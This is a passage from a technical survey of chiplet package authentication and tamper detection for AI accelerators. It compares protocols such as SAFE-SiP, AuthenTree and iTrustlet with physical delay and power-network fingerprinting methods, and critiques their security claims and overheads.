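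Tashdid and colleagues compare the size and speed of several such schemes in *AuthenTree*. They report that PQC-HI has a delay of 1 to 10 milliseconds per round. It can use Kyber, which sets up shared keys, either alone or with Dilithium, which produces signatures. On an FPGA, a chip with programmable logic, it fills 1,842 lookup tables (the basic logic cells) with Kyber alone and 76,999 with both. The signatures therefore account for nearly all the circuitry, but an outside verifier would need them to check a chiplet without holding any of its secrets.

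Other schemes protect the test port, the serial connection through which a tester reaches each die after assembly. Test data for one chiplet may pass through others. *GATE-SiP* (2024) addresses a malicious chiplet that blocks, alters or reads this data. Its protocol sends sensitive test patterns only to authenticated chiplets and encrypts only part of the data to save time. In simulation, the protocol added 6.74% to area and 14.31% to timing. Tashdid and colleagues write that GATE-SiP remains vulnerable to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which a die alters messages as it passes them on.

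SECT-HI encrypts the test outputs and embeds watermarks so that only verified packages go into service. Tashdid and colleagues put its area at 5.11 square millimetres and its delay at 280 milliseconds. *SAFET-HI* (Haidar, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) continues the work on encrypted testing.

Encrypted testing protects one chiplet's secrets from the other chiplets in the package. It gives much less protection against a packaging house that runs the tester, because the house may need the test keys to run the tests. PQC-HI has a different weakness if it relies on a single security module, because the packaging house installs that module.

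### Comparing secrets without revealing them

Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result from secret inputs without showing each other those inputs. For example, if a chiplet holds a secret identifier *x* and a verifier holds the vendor's record *y*, a multi-party computation could reveal whether *x* = *y* and nothing else.

A common method for two parties is the garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s. *Think Locally Before Computing Jointly* (Yu, Jin and De Micheli, 2026) describes how it works between a garbler and an evaluator.

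1. The two parties agree on a function and write it as a circuit of simple logic gates. For every wire, the garbler picks two long random labels, one for 0 and one for 1.
2. The garbler encrypts each gate's truth table. Suppose an AND gate has input wires *u* and *v* and output wire *w*. Its table is Enc(*w*₀; *u*₀, *v*₀), Enc(*w*₀; *u*₀, *v*₁), Enc(*w*₀; *u*₁, *v*₀) and Enc(*w*₁; *u*₁, *v*₁), where the labels after the semicolon are the keys.
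3. The garbler sends the tables, along with the labels for its own input bits. The evaluator gets the labels for its input bits through oblivious transfer, a protocol that gives it one label of each pair without revealing to the garbler which one.
4. The evaluator has one label per wire, so it can decrypt exactly one entry in each table. It works through the circuit to the last gate, and the garbler supplies the information that turns the final label into a 0 or a 1.

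The evaluator handles only random-looking labels, so it learns the result but none of the intermediate values.

Comparing two identifiers this way takes little computation or data. For 64-bit identifiers, the comparison uses 64 XOR gates, which detect whether two bits differ, and 63 AND gates. The XOR gates need almost no cryptography in modern versions of the protocol. At 32 bytes per AND gate, which is typical for 128-bit security, the tables total about 2 kilobytes.

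*MAGE* (2021) warns that reusing a garbled circuit with different inputs is insecure, so the garbler has to prepare a new one each time the inputs change. The basic protocol also assumes semi-honest parties, which follow the rules but try to learn more than they should. A counterfeit chiplet cannot be relied on to follow the rules. Yu and colleagues note that a protocol for dishonest parties needs extra checks, such as checking that the garbler garbled the right function.

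### SAFE-SiP: a check by one trusted chiplet

SAFE-SiP is meant to let the integrator, who designs the package, check chiplets without learning the vendors' secrets. Tashdid and colleagues use "signature" to mean an identifying string of bits, not a digitally signed message.

1. Each vendor builds a signature circuit, a garbling circuit and a SHA-256 hash core into its chiplet, and supplies reference signatures.
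2. The integrator designs the interposer and sends the parts to a packaging house, which may be dishonest. The packaging house returns the assembled package.
3. The integrator powers up the package and starts the check through the chiplets' standard test circuits. Each chiplet produces its signature and garbles it with random numbers.
4. Each chiplet hashes the garbled signature before sending it out.
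5. A trusted chiplet, designed by the integrator, compares the results with what the vendors' references predict.
6. If they match, the package stores the hashes in one-time programmable memory, such as fuses.
7. At every later boot, the chiplets produce their hashes again. The system compares them with the stored ones and disables any chiplet whose hash doesn't match.

The garbling step replaces bit *i* of a signature *S* with a longer random string. A 0 becomes *r*₀ⁱ ‖ *L*₀ and a 1 becomes *r*₁ⁱ ‖ *L*₁, where *r*₁ⁱ is *r*₀ⁱ with every bit flipped. A signature of *W* bits turns into a garbled signature *G*(*S*) of *W* · κ bits, where κ is a security parameter that sets the length of the random parts. With *W* = 64 and κ = 64, *G*(*S*) has 4,096 bits. For a package with four chiplets, the last two formulas are

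*H* = Hash(*G*(*S*₁), *G*(*S*₂), *G*(*S*₃), *G*(*S*₄)) and *E* = Eval(*H*).

SAFE-SiP's formulas don't describe a complete garbled circuit. *Verifiable Computations with RAM-like Running Times* (2018) gives the standard construction, in which garbling a function *f* produces a garbled function *F*, encoding information *e* and decoding information *d*. The input *x* is encoded as *X* = En(*e*, *x*), evaluation gives *Y* = Ev(*F*, *X*), and De(*d*, *Y*) is the answer. SAFE-SiP's formulas specify the encoding step but no garbled function *F*. They also apply the evaluation to a hash, but an evaluator needs the labels themselves and can't recover them from a hash.

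The formulas may not hide the signature. As written, *L*₀ and *L*₁ don't vary from bit to bit, so anyone who saw *G*(*S*) could sort its pieces into two groups by their endings, leaving only two candidates for *S*. The hash in step 4 would prevent this, provided the garbled signature never leaves the chiplet in any other form. In that case the garbling adds little to the protection the hash provides.

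Steps 3 and 7 also conflict. If a chiplet picks new random numbers at each boot, *G*(*S*) and its hash change, so the hash will almost never match the one in memory. If the chiplet reuses its old random numbers, the hashes match, but a false chiplet can pass by replaying a recorded hash. Tashdid and colleagues claim to use both new random numbers and a stored hash, but they don't explain how the two can work together. An assurer should ask for this explanation before relying on the scheme.

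SAFE-SiP works without a dedicated security chiplet, but the chiplet that does the comparison must be trustworthy. In an accelerator, this would probably be an I/O or compute die, so the designer would depend on one die, much as in the manifest scheme. The reference signatures are another weak point, because an integrator that holds them in readable form already has the secrets that garbling is supposed to hide from it.

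#### The overhead and the 2¹⁹² claim

Tashdid and colleagues report an average area overhead of 3.05% across five designs, each tested at κ = 32 and κ = 64. The figure comes from synthesis, in which software turns a design into logic gates and estimates their size. At κ = 64 alone, the overhead averages 3.76% and ranges from 1.84% to 7.92%. Power rises by 2.37% to 34.08% at that setting, with the largest relative increase in the smallest design.

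A check at κ = 64 takes 192 clock cycles, which is 1.92 microseconds at the 100 megahertz used in synthesis. The paper also mentions a 1 gigahertz clock, but the design's longest signal path takes 8.5 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to about 118 megahertz.

The claimed complexity of 2¹⁹² is supposed to be the number of attempts a brute-force attack needs. Tashdid and colleagues calculate it as *q* · 2⁶⁴ · 2¹²⁸, where *q* is the difficulty of guessing the signature, 2⁶⁴ comes from the 64-bit random number generator and 2¹²⁸ comes from SHA-256.

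The estimate should not include the last factor, 2¹²⁸, because an attacker who guesses a signature and a random number can test the guess with one hash operation. The attack then needs about *q* · 2⁶⁴ attempts. For an unpredictable 64-bit signature, that is 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible. If the attacker already knows the signature, it is only 2⁶⁴, which is feasible with specialised hashing hardware. Neither estimate applies to an attacker who replays a valid answer, because that attacker doesn't have to guess.

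### AuthenTree: a decision by several chiplets

AuthenTree spreads the decision across several of the integrator's own chiplets, so that a single false one can't approve the rest. Tashdid and colleagues also drop the garbling circuit because they concluded that hashing alone is enough.

The integrator's chiplets first check each other. Those that pass form a trusted group, which checks the remaining chiplets. Each remaining chiplet hashes its signature, which ideally comes from a PUF. A fresh random number in every session prevents replay. The group holds the secret material in shares. In the simplest form of secret sharing, three chiplets hold *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ with *S* = *s*₁ ⊕ *s*₂ ⊕ *s*₃, and any two shares reveal nothing about *S*.

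Before the group rejects a chiplet that fails, other members check it again, over different wires where the interposer has them. A chiplet that fails over every route is probably counterfeit or broken, while one that fails over only one route probably has a bad connection. In an example in the paper, two chiplets give inconsistent results, and the second round shows that one is unauthenticated and the other has a wiring problem.

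Distinguishing bad dies from bad connections is useful because it reduces false alarms, and a factory that sees many false alarms will soon ignore them. But tampered wiring can also look like a bad connection. Tashdid and colleagues recommend fixing a bad connection instead of excluding the chiplet, but the wiring in a sealed accelerator is hard to repair. A cluster of connection faults from one packaging line deserves an investigation.

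The paper is unclear about how many chiplets have to agree. In one passage, a threshold number is enough, but in another, the loss of any single share makes authentication fail, so every member must take part. A package can tolerate a faulty die under the threshold rule, but if every member must take part, any one of them can stop the whole package from authenticating. If a group has only two members and they disagree, there is no majority to settle which one is wrong, so a Rubin package would need at least one I/O chiplet in the group as well as its two compute dies.

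Tashdid and colleagues report an area overhead of 0.48% to 2.02%, or about 7,000 square micrometres per design, and a latency under 1 microsecond. The latency is based on one SHA-256 hash, which takes 96 cycles at 1 gigahertz, or about 0.1 microseconds. Repeated checks over other routes would add to it. They report a power overhead below 0.5% in the abstract, but their table lists 1.83% for one design and an average of 0.58%.

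Comparing these percentages with SAFE-SiP's is risky. Both papers use the same five designs and the same 14-nanometre cell library, yet every design is about 3.68 times as large in the SAFE-SiP paper. Such a constant ratio suggests that one set of areas was rescaled. If so, AuthenTree's reported fourteenfold saving in area over SAFE-SiP might be closer to fourfold. Each design also has the same baseline power in both papers, even though one paper used a clock ten times as fast, which normally increases power.

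The low latency also depends on doing very little multi-party computation. *InterPUF* (Tashdid et al.) specifies a real garbled circuit that includes a hash and uses oblivious transfer, and estimates 0.6 to 1.0 megabytes of data and 5 to 30 microseconds per chiplet.

### The Lübeck scheme: a root of trust with a firewall

*Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation of System-in-Package* (Ewert, Neskovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that keeps the central root of trust and aims to give each chiplet only a small part of the work. Its circuit, iTrustlet, combines a PUF with authenticated encryption, which hides a message and exposes any change to it. Together with a conventional root of trust, iTrustlet is meant to establish that nobody has altered or replaced the chiplets, and to make them traceable.

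Ewert and colleagues also add a hardware firewall that protects the package while it is in use, and iTrustlet secures updates to the firewall's rules. The firewall is a sensible addition because a chiplet that passes an identity check can still misbehave later. The scheme adds 1.24% to area and 1.84% to power on an FPGA, and 0.49% to area and 1.2% to power in a version for a custom chip.

A buyer still has to trust the root of trust, and whoever recorded the PUF responses during enrolment.

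### How the protocols handle four attacks

The table gives the likely result of each attack. "Hidden circuits" means a genuine die with a valid identity and a Trojan inside it.

| Scheme | Swapped die | Replayed answer | Dishonest packaging house | Hidden circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE-SiP and SECT-HI | Detection during testing, if the new die lacks the right key | Depends on a fresh value in each session | Little protection if the house holds the test keys | No detection |
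| PQC-HI | Detection, if each die has its own key | Detection, if the challenge is fresh | The house may be able to replace the security module too | No detection |
| SAFE-SiP | Detection of a die with a different signature | No detection if the stored hash stays the same | Detection only if someone else runs the first check | No detection |
| AuthenTree | Detection, if each die has its own signature | Detection | The house has to defeat several dies at once | No detection |
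| iTrustlet | Detection, if enrolment was honest | Detection, if the challenge is fresh | Depends on who ran enrolment | No detection, but the firewall may limit the damage |

#### A swapped die

All these protocols should reject a crude counterfeit that has no valid secret. Substituted genuine dies are harder to detect. SAFE-SiP gets its signature from a watermark circuit. If the watermark is part of the design, every copy of the die produces the same signature, so a die of the right type but a lower grade passes. A PUF avoids this if the verifier also has a manifest of each die's grade.

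A swapped memory stack would probably go unnoticed. The protocols require every part to contain a signature circuit, and a memory maker would have to add one to the stack's base die.

#### A replayed answer

A fresh random number in each session prevents simple replay if the chiplet's response depends on that number, but it doesn't stop a relayed answer.

#### A colluding packaging house

SAFE-SiP's best protection is that the package goes back to the integrator after assembly, and the integrator runs the first check. An accelerator designer might skip this step and leave the first check to whoever runs final test, which may be the packaging house. If so, the packaging house can fit a substitute die and store that die's hash in the one-time memory, and every later boot will accept the substitute as genuine.

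The packaging house could also collude with others. Tashdid and colleagues argue that a vendor's signature stays secret even if the integrator and the foundry collude. For package identity, collusion with a chiplet vendor is more troubling, because the vendor can supply a valid reference for any die it likes and none of the protocols detects this.

AuthenTree makes it much harder to swap the root-of-trust die, because the other dies in the group would reject the new one. This helps against the easiest high-harm change, which is substituting a genuine root-of-trust chiplet enrolled for another product. But the threshold protects only against attackers who control some of the dies in the group but not all. In today's accelerators, one foundry typically makes all the integrator's logic dies. A dishonest foundry could alter every die in the group, in which case having five of them vote would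 add no protection.

Checking a hashed PUF signature relies on a shared secret, because someone must hold the signature or shares of it. A packaging house that copied the signature during enrolment could later build a die that gives correct answers. Public-key signatures avoid this problem if the die generates its own private key.

#### A genuine die with hidden circuits

Authentication can't find Trojans, because a die altered before enrolment has a valid identity and responds correctly. Tashdid and colleagues acknowledge this for AuthenTree, as they did for SAFE-SiP, and leave functional Trojans to separate security testing.

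A firewall like iTrustlet's can keep such a die from accessing memory it has no permission to use. But Williams and colleagues point out that a malicious chiplet can infer its neighbours' memory access patterns from delays on a shared network, without making any forbidden requests for the firewall to block.

### What the prototypes say about accelerators

None of these results comes from a finished multi-die package. *GATE-SiP* relies on simulation. Tashdid and colleagues synthesised SAFE-SiP, and synthesised AuthenTree for both a custom chip and an FPGA. Ewert and colleagues report FPGA and custom-chip implementations, but a custom-chip figure doesn't by itself mean that anyone fabricated the chip.

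The security experiments are less thorough than the overhead measurements. In SAFE-SiP's fault test, disturbing the inputs changed up to 49.41% of the output bits, close to the 50% expected of unrelated random strings. In AuthenTree's denial-of-service test, leaving out one share changed the hash. Both results, like those of AuthenTree's bit-flipping test, confirm only that SHA-256 works.

Tashdid and colleagues describe SAFE-SiP's benchmarks as five packages based on RISC-V, an open processor instruction set, but the area table lists single designs rather than packages. Two of the five, Ariane and CVA6, belong to one processor family, since Ariane is an earlier name for CVA6. OR1200 uses a different instruction set from RISC-V, and NVDLA is an open-source deep-learning accelerator from NVIDIA. The largest design is 5.5 square millimetres, and a Rubin compute die is about 150 times that size.

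Accelerator dies are so large that the area these protocols add hardly matters. SAFE-SiP adds about 0.1 square millimetres, roughly 0.01% of a Rubin compute die, and AuthenTree adds even less. Even Caliptra, a complete root-of-trust block, is negligible on a die that large. Speed hardly matters either. Checking 24 parts in turn at 10 milliseconds each would take about a quarter of a second, a small delay for a server that may run for weeks. AuthenTree's savings may well matter in a tiny, cheap chiplet, but they are a poor reason to give up public-key signatures in an accelerator.

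The wiring carries over less well to accelerators, because AuthenTree's second round needs alternative routes and an accelerator's memory stack normally connects to only one die. Tashdid and colleagues acknowledge that in a 3D stack a bottom chiplet can block the authentication of the one above it. They rely on parallel, independent checks to prevent this in 2.5D packages. In the MI455X, a malicious fabric die could probably block or alter the responses of the four accelerator dies above it.

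SAFE-SiP also starts its check through the test circuits at every boot, so a designer would have to leave at least part of the test interface working in the field, although locking it before sale is safer.

The larger mismatch is that SAFE-SiP hides one vendor's signatures from another vendor and from the integrator, while in a current accelerator one company typically designs all the compute dies and has no need to hide their identities from itself. That company can give each die an ordinary key pair, use the manifest as the list of expected keys, and keep the most useful part of AuthenTree, the mutual check between dies.

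## Measuring the assembled package from the inside

Die keys can't expose a relayed answer, altered wiring, an added die that stays silent, or a swapped memory stack that has no key. A trusted die could detect some of these by measuring its physical surroundings, because the nearby dies, wires and power supply slightly affect the signals it receives.

Researchers have tried timing the signals from a neighbouring die, sensing the power network that the dies share, and timing signals through switches in the interposer. The evidence comes from FPGAs and simulations, not from accelerators.

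### Timing the wires between two dies

Deric and Holcomb designed their method for a zero-trust model, in which no supplier, packaging house or neighbouring die is trusted without a check. Only the measuring die has to be trustworthy. It times signals from its neighbour and compares the delays with a stored record. The delays vary at random from one package to the next, so together they work as a physical unclonable function (PUF).

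The prototype runs on an FPGA with three dies on a passive interposer. It measures delays in four steps.

1. The neighbouring die repeatedly sends a known pattern over one interposer wire.
2. The receiving die shifts its sampling clock in steps of about 14 picoseconds. If it samples too early, it misses a rising signal and reads 0 instead of 1.
3. The receiving die counts the misses at each step and estimates the clock shift at which it would miss half of the rising signals. That shift is the wire's delay.
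4. The receiving die does the same for a nearby wire and subtracts one delay from the other. The difference is the output of one cell of the PUF.

The subtraction removes most of the clock's effect because both wires use the same clock path. The prototype measures 288 wires, which gives 144 cells. In one trial, the average wire delay was 673 picoseconds.

To compare two measurements, Deric and Holcomb add up the changes in all the cells:

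*d* = Σ |*D*ₛ − *D*′ₛ|, for *s* = 1 to 144,

where *D*ₛ and *D*′ₛ are the outputs of cell *s* in the two measurements. They tested dozens of FPGAs, mostly in Amazon's cloud, and drew their distance figures from 100 trials on each of 20 devices. Two measurements of the same device differed by 68.3 picoseconds on average and never by more than 124.0. Measurements of different devices differed by 847.7 on average and never by less than 686.0.

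#### Choosing a threshold

Any threshold between 124 and 686 picoseconds would have classified all of these comparisons correctly. Deric and Holcomb fit a normal curve to each group and get a threshold of 150.3 picoseconds, where they estimate that the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed substitution are each 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴. Twenty devices are too few to support an estimate that small. The means and standard deviations they report would also put the threshold at which the two probabilities are equal nearer 166 picoseconds.

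A threshold of 300 picoseconds would be safer for detecting swaps. It is more than twice the largest same-device distance, which leaves room for heat and ageing, and less than half the smallest different-device distance.

The figures for different devices are larger than a single swap would produce, because two devices differ in all their dies and in the interposer. If the sending and receiving dies contribute equally to the variation, replacing one of them would give a distance of about 600 picoseconds (848/√2), which is still twice the threshold.

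#### Why one altered wire is harder to find

Deric and Holcomb estimate that a probe would slow a wire by about 4%. On a typical wire here, that would be a delay of 27 picoseconds. The table compares this delay with the effect of swapping a die.

| Comparison | Change in each cell | Total over 144 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Same device, measured twice | About 0.5 ps | 68 ps |
| One wire 4% slower | 27 ps in one cell, about 0.5 ps in the rest | About 95 ps |
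| One die swapped (estimate) | About 4 ps | About 600 ps |
| Different device | About 6 ps | 848 ps |

A swapped die changes every cell a little, and the changes add up. The slowed wire changes one cell by more than fifty times its normal noise, but the total is still within the range of an untouched device. Deric and Holcomb acknowledge that detecting a probe may need a criterion sensitive to changes in a few wires. For instance, the receiving die could also raise an alarm if any single cell moves by more than 10 picoseconds.

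This method works only for the wires it measures. The FPGA has 17,280 wires across each boundary between dies, and the prototype times fewer than 2% of them. An attacker who altered one wire at random would almost certainly pick one that the prototype doesn't time. Measuring more wires takes more time or circuitry.

Deric's dissertation, *Evaluation of Defense and Attack Strategies for Chiplet-Based Systems* (2025), tested delay sensors against contactless laser probing and concluded that the sensors don't protect adequately. The change in delay is too small to separate from noise and local heating.

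#### What the fingerprint identifies

The fingerprint comes mostly from the dies. Deric and Holcomb measured the same wires with falling signals instead of rising ones, which uses different transistors, and found a correlation of only 0.054 between the two sets of results. Driving the wires from the opposite end gave a correlation of 0.045. If random variation in the interposer wires were the main source of the fingerprint, both correlations would have been high.

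The measured delays depend partly on the transistors in each die, so the fingerprint is good for detecting a swapped die. For the same reason, a matching fingerprint is weaker evidence about the interposer. An interposer with normal wires between the measured points but changes elsewhere could produce much the same delays.

The method also makes the relay attack on key checks harder, because the false die's own transistors produce the signals that reach the receiving die. The delays of those signals would not match a fingerprint taken from the genuine die.

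An accelerator designer would have to build the measurement in. Intel's AIB and the open Bunch of Wires standard both include adjustable delay lines in the receiver, and Deric and Holcomb expect the method to transfer easily. TSMC's interface has similar controls, but users can't access them. The design uses about 0.3% of the FPGA's logic and 0.8 watts, which would be trivial in an accelerator.

The method might also identify individual memory stacks. A compute die could write a known pattern to a stack, read it back and time the returning signals. Unlike a serial number, the delays would be hard to copy. This is speculative, because Deric and Holcomb tested only links between logic dies.

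### Sensing the shared power network

Timing measurements need a signal wire, so they can't reveal a die connected only to power. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) instead measures the power delivery network, the wiring and components that bring current from the voltage regulator to the dies.

They estimate impedance, *Z*, which determines how far the voltage moves when the current changes at frequency *f*: Δ*V* = *Z*(*f*) · Δ*I*. Every circuit attached to the network adds some capacitance, even when idle. A part of the network with inductance *L* and capacitance *C* resonates at *f* = 1/(2π√(*LC*)), so extra capacitance lowers the resonant frequency. The impedance comes mainly from the voltage regulator and circuit board at low frequencies, and from the dies and interposer at high ones.

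ChipletQuake puts actuators and sensors on one trusted die. A measurement works as follows.

1. The actuators are long chains of inverters, very simple logic gates that here serve only to draw current. The trusted die switches them on and off at a chosen frequency, which makes the shared supply voltage ripple.
2. Each sensor, a time-to-digital converter, sends a signal down a line of delay elements and records how far it gets before the next clock edge. A lower voltage slows the signal, so it passes fewer elements.
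3. The trusted die takes a second reading with the actuators off and compares the two, which removes slow changes in temperature or voltage.
4. It repeats this at other frequencies. Most of the tests used 20 or 50 frequencies between 100 and 900 megahertz.
5. A computer compares the resulting profile with a reference profile.

#### The tests on one FPGA model

Monfared and colleagues used a single model, an AMD FPGA with three logic dies and high-bandwidth memory. They put the sensors on one logic die and changed the circuits programmed into the others. To decide whether two sets of measurements differed, they calculated Welch's *t* at each frequency:

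*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

where *x̄* is the mean of a set, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of measurements. They counted |*t*| above 4.5 as a difference.

The interposer test compared a design with 129 links between two dies to one with 133, using 1,000 measurements of each. The method reportedly detected the change. It also distinguished two layouts of the same circuit on the farthest die, using 500 measurements of each.

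The Trojan test used a public benchmark, an AES encryption circuit with a small addition that leaks the key through its power consumption. With 500 measurements per set, the sensors on the neighbouring die distinguished the infected circuit from the clean one. Between two sets from the clean circuit, |*t*| stayed below 4.5. The method doesn't need the Trojan to be active, which is an advantage over sensors that rely on detecting unusual activity.

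However, going from 129 to 133 links in the interposer test changed only the circuits that drive and receive signals in the dies. The metal in the interposer stayed the same, because all of the FPGA's interposer wires are there from the start and a design only selects which ones to use. The test shows that the sensors respond to small electrical changes near the interposer, but an extra branch on an interposer wire might be easier or harder to detect.

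With 1,000 measurements in each set, a difference of only a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to bring *t* to 4.5. Ordinary manufacturing variation could easily make two genuine packages differ by that much. The *t* criterion therefore suits comparing a package with its own earlier record, but it would probably reject many genuine packages if the reference came from a different one.

Speed is less of a problem. Collecting 500 measurements at 50 frequencies took about 65 minutes, partly because of a slow data link. An owner could do that on delivery, but it would hardly be practical at every boot.

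#### Could it find an added die?

In principle, this is the best of the three methods for finding a silent die. An added die that draws power adds capacitance to the network whether or not it responds to messages. A blank filler die with no electrical connection would add almost no capacitance, so finding it would require X-ray or acoustic imaging.

Monfared and colleagues didn't add a physical die. An accelerator would also be harder to measure than their FPGA. The interposer can carry separate supplies for logic, input/output circuits and memory, so a sensor on a compute die may receive only a weak signal from a memory stack. The signal also weakens with distance. In a package as large as AMD's MI455X, a designer would probably need sensors on several dies.

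### Delay paths in a programmable interposer

InterPUF, the scheme by Tashdid and colleagues for interposers with programmable switches, puts the measuring circuits in the interposer. The interposer contains a mesh of routing tiles, each with a short chain of switches. A controller sends signals along two routes of similar length at the same time, and an arbiter circuit records which arrives first as a single bit.

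Tashdid and colleagues estimate that a mesh of 16 by 16 tiles would supply 320 to 640 bits, of which 60% to 80% would be stable enough to use. They want 256 stable bits, which the controller hashes into a single value that represents the interposer. At the low end, only 192 bits would be stable, so a designer would need to plan for more than the minimum number of routes.

#### The simulated results

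Tashdid and colleagues simulated five chips and report a reliability of about 98%, meaning the share of bits that stay the same when the controller repeats a measurement. Uniqueness, the share of bits that differ between two chips, was about 0.46, where 0.5 is ideal. The simulator gives each chip its own random delays, so these figures depend on how well that randomness matches real interposers. Tashdid and colleagues have not yet built an FPGA or silicon prototype.

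A bit reliability of 98% also doesn't make a hash of those bits reliable, because one wrong bit changes the whole hash. If each of 256 bits repeats independently with a probability of 0.98, all of them repeat less than 1% of the time. The design should do much better because it discards unstable bits, takes majority votes and allows for stored correction data. But an assurer needs to know how often the complete hash repeats, and the simulation gives only the reliability of the bits.

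The added circuitry occupies about 812 square micrometres, or 0.23% of the area of a small 0.35-square-millimetre processor core. This area is negligible for an accelerator. The main drawback is the need for a programmable interposer, since a passive one can't hold switches or arbiters.

#### A check that needs no reference device

InterPUF's most useful idea is a self-check that compares routes within one interposer. The check relies on a switch delaying a signal more in its crossed setting than in its straight one.

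The controller sets every switch on two matching routes, A and B, to crossed and races the routes against each other. Suppose A wins. The controller then changes the switches on B to straight, one at a time, until B wins consistently. The threshold *Z*\* is the number of switches it changed. If B was originally behind by Δ and each straightened switch saves a time δ, *Z*\* is roughly Δ/δ, rounded up.

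According to Tashdid and colleagues, an untampered interposer should give similar values of *Z*\* for all its pairs of routes. A hidden circuit or a detour on one route adds delay and makes that route's pair an outlier. The other routes serve as the reference, so the test doesn't require a known-good interposer.

The check can miss any alteration that adds less delay than one switch setting, and it would miss a change that affects all routes equally. It can't detect a swapped die, because the dies are only the end points of the routes. Tashdid and colleagues don't report testing the check on an altered route, so its sensitivity is unknown.

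### When the reference records an altered package

A designer can enrol a die's key at wafer sort, but can't enrol the delay between two dies until the packaging house has joined them. If the house fitted the wrong die, the first measurement will accurately record the delay with the wrong die in place, and every later check against it will pass.

Most published designs have this limitation. MITRE's patent *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (granted June 2026) uses the first measurement as the baseline for confirming that nobody has altered the chiplets or the interposer. Monfared and colleagues likewise require stored references before testing begins. In both cases, the check can show that the package hasn't changed since enrolment, but not that it was correct at enrolment.

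These methods begin to work only after encapsulation, when swapping a die has become very difficult, and this is a serious limitation. They are still useful against someone who exchanges the whole package between final test and delivery, or adds a probe later. A designer could include the package's fingerprint in its signed manifest, and the buyer could then confirm on delivery that the package is the one that was tested.

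There are three main replies to the problem of an altered first package, and they address different parts of it.

#### Trusted enrolment

The designer can control who takes the first measurement. Tashdid and colleagues would run InterPUF's enrolment on the packaging house's tester, but with a signed test program and a hardware security module that keeps signed logs. The results go to the designer's repository, and the packaging house keeps only pass/fail records and other non-sensitive logs.

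Trusted enrolment makes the measurement much harder to falsify, but if the package has already been compromised, even an accurate measurement gives a wrong reference. Someone must therefore also establish what the package contains, for example by supervising its assembly or checking it with X-ray imaging and die keys. The designer could do this for every package or for a random sample. A sample would give reliable references for those packages and some idea of how genuine packages vary, but it wouldn't prove that the rest are genuine.

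#### Comparing many packages

An assurer can also look for packages that are outliers in the population. Deric and Holcomb fit a statistical model to 5,760 wire delays from 20 devices. The model predicts each delay from the wire's device, column, site within the column and position within the site. Its prediction errors had a standard deviation of 7.3 picoseconds.

The model could flag a wire that was wrong from the start. An extra delay of 27 picoseconds would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the prediction. If prediction errors in good packages follow a normal curve, at least one of the 288 measured wires would exceed that threshold by chance in about one package in 30. If the die measured all 17,280 wires at a boundary, there would be about two false alarms per package, so the assurer would need a higher threshold or a follow-up test.

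Comparing a package with a population of others doesn't detect the easiest swap, in which one genuine die replaces another of the same type, because each die has its own random fingerprint and both look normal. The method is better suited to detecting a die of a different design or an added load on a wire. It also fails if the packaging house makes the same change to every package, unless the assurer has packages from another plant or an earlier period for comparison.

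*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) addresses a related problem by using statistical clustering to look for an anomalous group among electromagnetic measurements. It argues that comparing against known-good reference chips is impractical in distributed manufacturing. The title indicates that the method targets triggered Trojans, so it may miss dormant ones.

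Parts of one package can also serve as references for each other, as in InterPUF's self-check. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava, 2022) pairs two paths in one chip that pass through the same types of logic gate. Manufacturing differences between chips affect both paths similarly, while a Trojan slows only the path it sits on. In simulation, the method found every Trojan, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

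An accelerator has many repeated structures to compare, such as eight memory stacks of the same type. A stack of another make might stand out from the other seven, though not if the packaging house replaced all eight. False alarms matter more at production volume. At a false alarm rate of 3%, an inspector who tested 100,000 good packages would have to investigate up to 3,000 of them.

#### Predicting the reference from the design

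The most direct solution is to calculate what measurements a genuine package should produce. Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024), in *Parasitic Circus*, tried this with a circuit board by simulating how its power network would reflect signals from 1 megahertz to 1 gigahertz, then measuring the real board. Even with no components fitted, the simulated and measured curves were 17.2 megahertz apart, which they attribute to impurities in the board material.

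To allow for such shifts, they compared the curves with dynamic time warping, which stretches one curve to fit the other and scores the remaining difference. They imitated tampering by adding capacitors. The matching board scored lowest against every simulated design, but the margins varied widely. A board with two capacitors scored 23.8 against its own simulation, while boards with five or more scored above 1,200.

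Other cases were much closer. The seven-capacitor board scored 170 against its own simulation but only 60 against the five-capacitor simulation. A threshold loose enough to accept this board as genuine would also accept it as the five-capacitor design, despite its two extra capacitors, so the verifier needs a separate threshold for each design.

When the simulation included a capacitor on a neighbouring power network, the correct board scored 30 and a board without that capacitor scored 33. Mutual coupling made the difference barely measurable. A swapped memory stack on its own supply could be similarly hard to detect from a compute die's power network.

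Safa and colleagues stress that the simulation needs good values for the small unintended resistances and inductances in each component, which even vendors may not know precisely. For an accelerator, the designer would need these values for its own dies, the interposer and each memory maker's stacks. The simulation also couldn't predict the random part of a delay fingerprint, so a design-based reference can help find the wrong type of part or an extra load, but not a genuine die swapped for an identical one.

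### Ageing, temperature and power noise

A package also changes without tampering, so a threshold that is too tight will fail untampered packages. If the owner loosens it to stop these false alarms, small alterations will pass.

#### Heat and power noise

Deric and Holcomb tested the effects of heat and power noise by adding 38,400 oscillators to each of the three dies to waste power. They gradually switched on more oscillators over 30 minutes, which raised the temperature by about 25 degrees Celsius. The average wire delay increased by 24.6 picoseconds, or 3.7%. Some wires were about twice as sensitive to heat as others, so subtracting one wire's delay from its neighbour's didn't fully cancel the change. Without correction, hot and cool measurements of the same device differed almost as much as measurements of different devices.

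Each wire's delay rose almost linearly with temperature, so the researchers recorded how fast it changed relative to the average delay of all the wires. They could then use the average to correct each wire's delay for temperature without a temperature sensor. After correction, even the comparisons with the largest temperature differences were only slightly worse than normal.

This is encouraging for accelerators, but the test covered only 25 degrees on one FPGA model. *NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 79 delay sensors on another FPGA from 0 to 80 degrees. Some sensors became faster as the chip warmed and others slower, depending on their position. A designer can't assume one correction works for the whole die, and should calibrate each sensor over the full temperature range.

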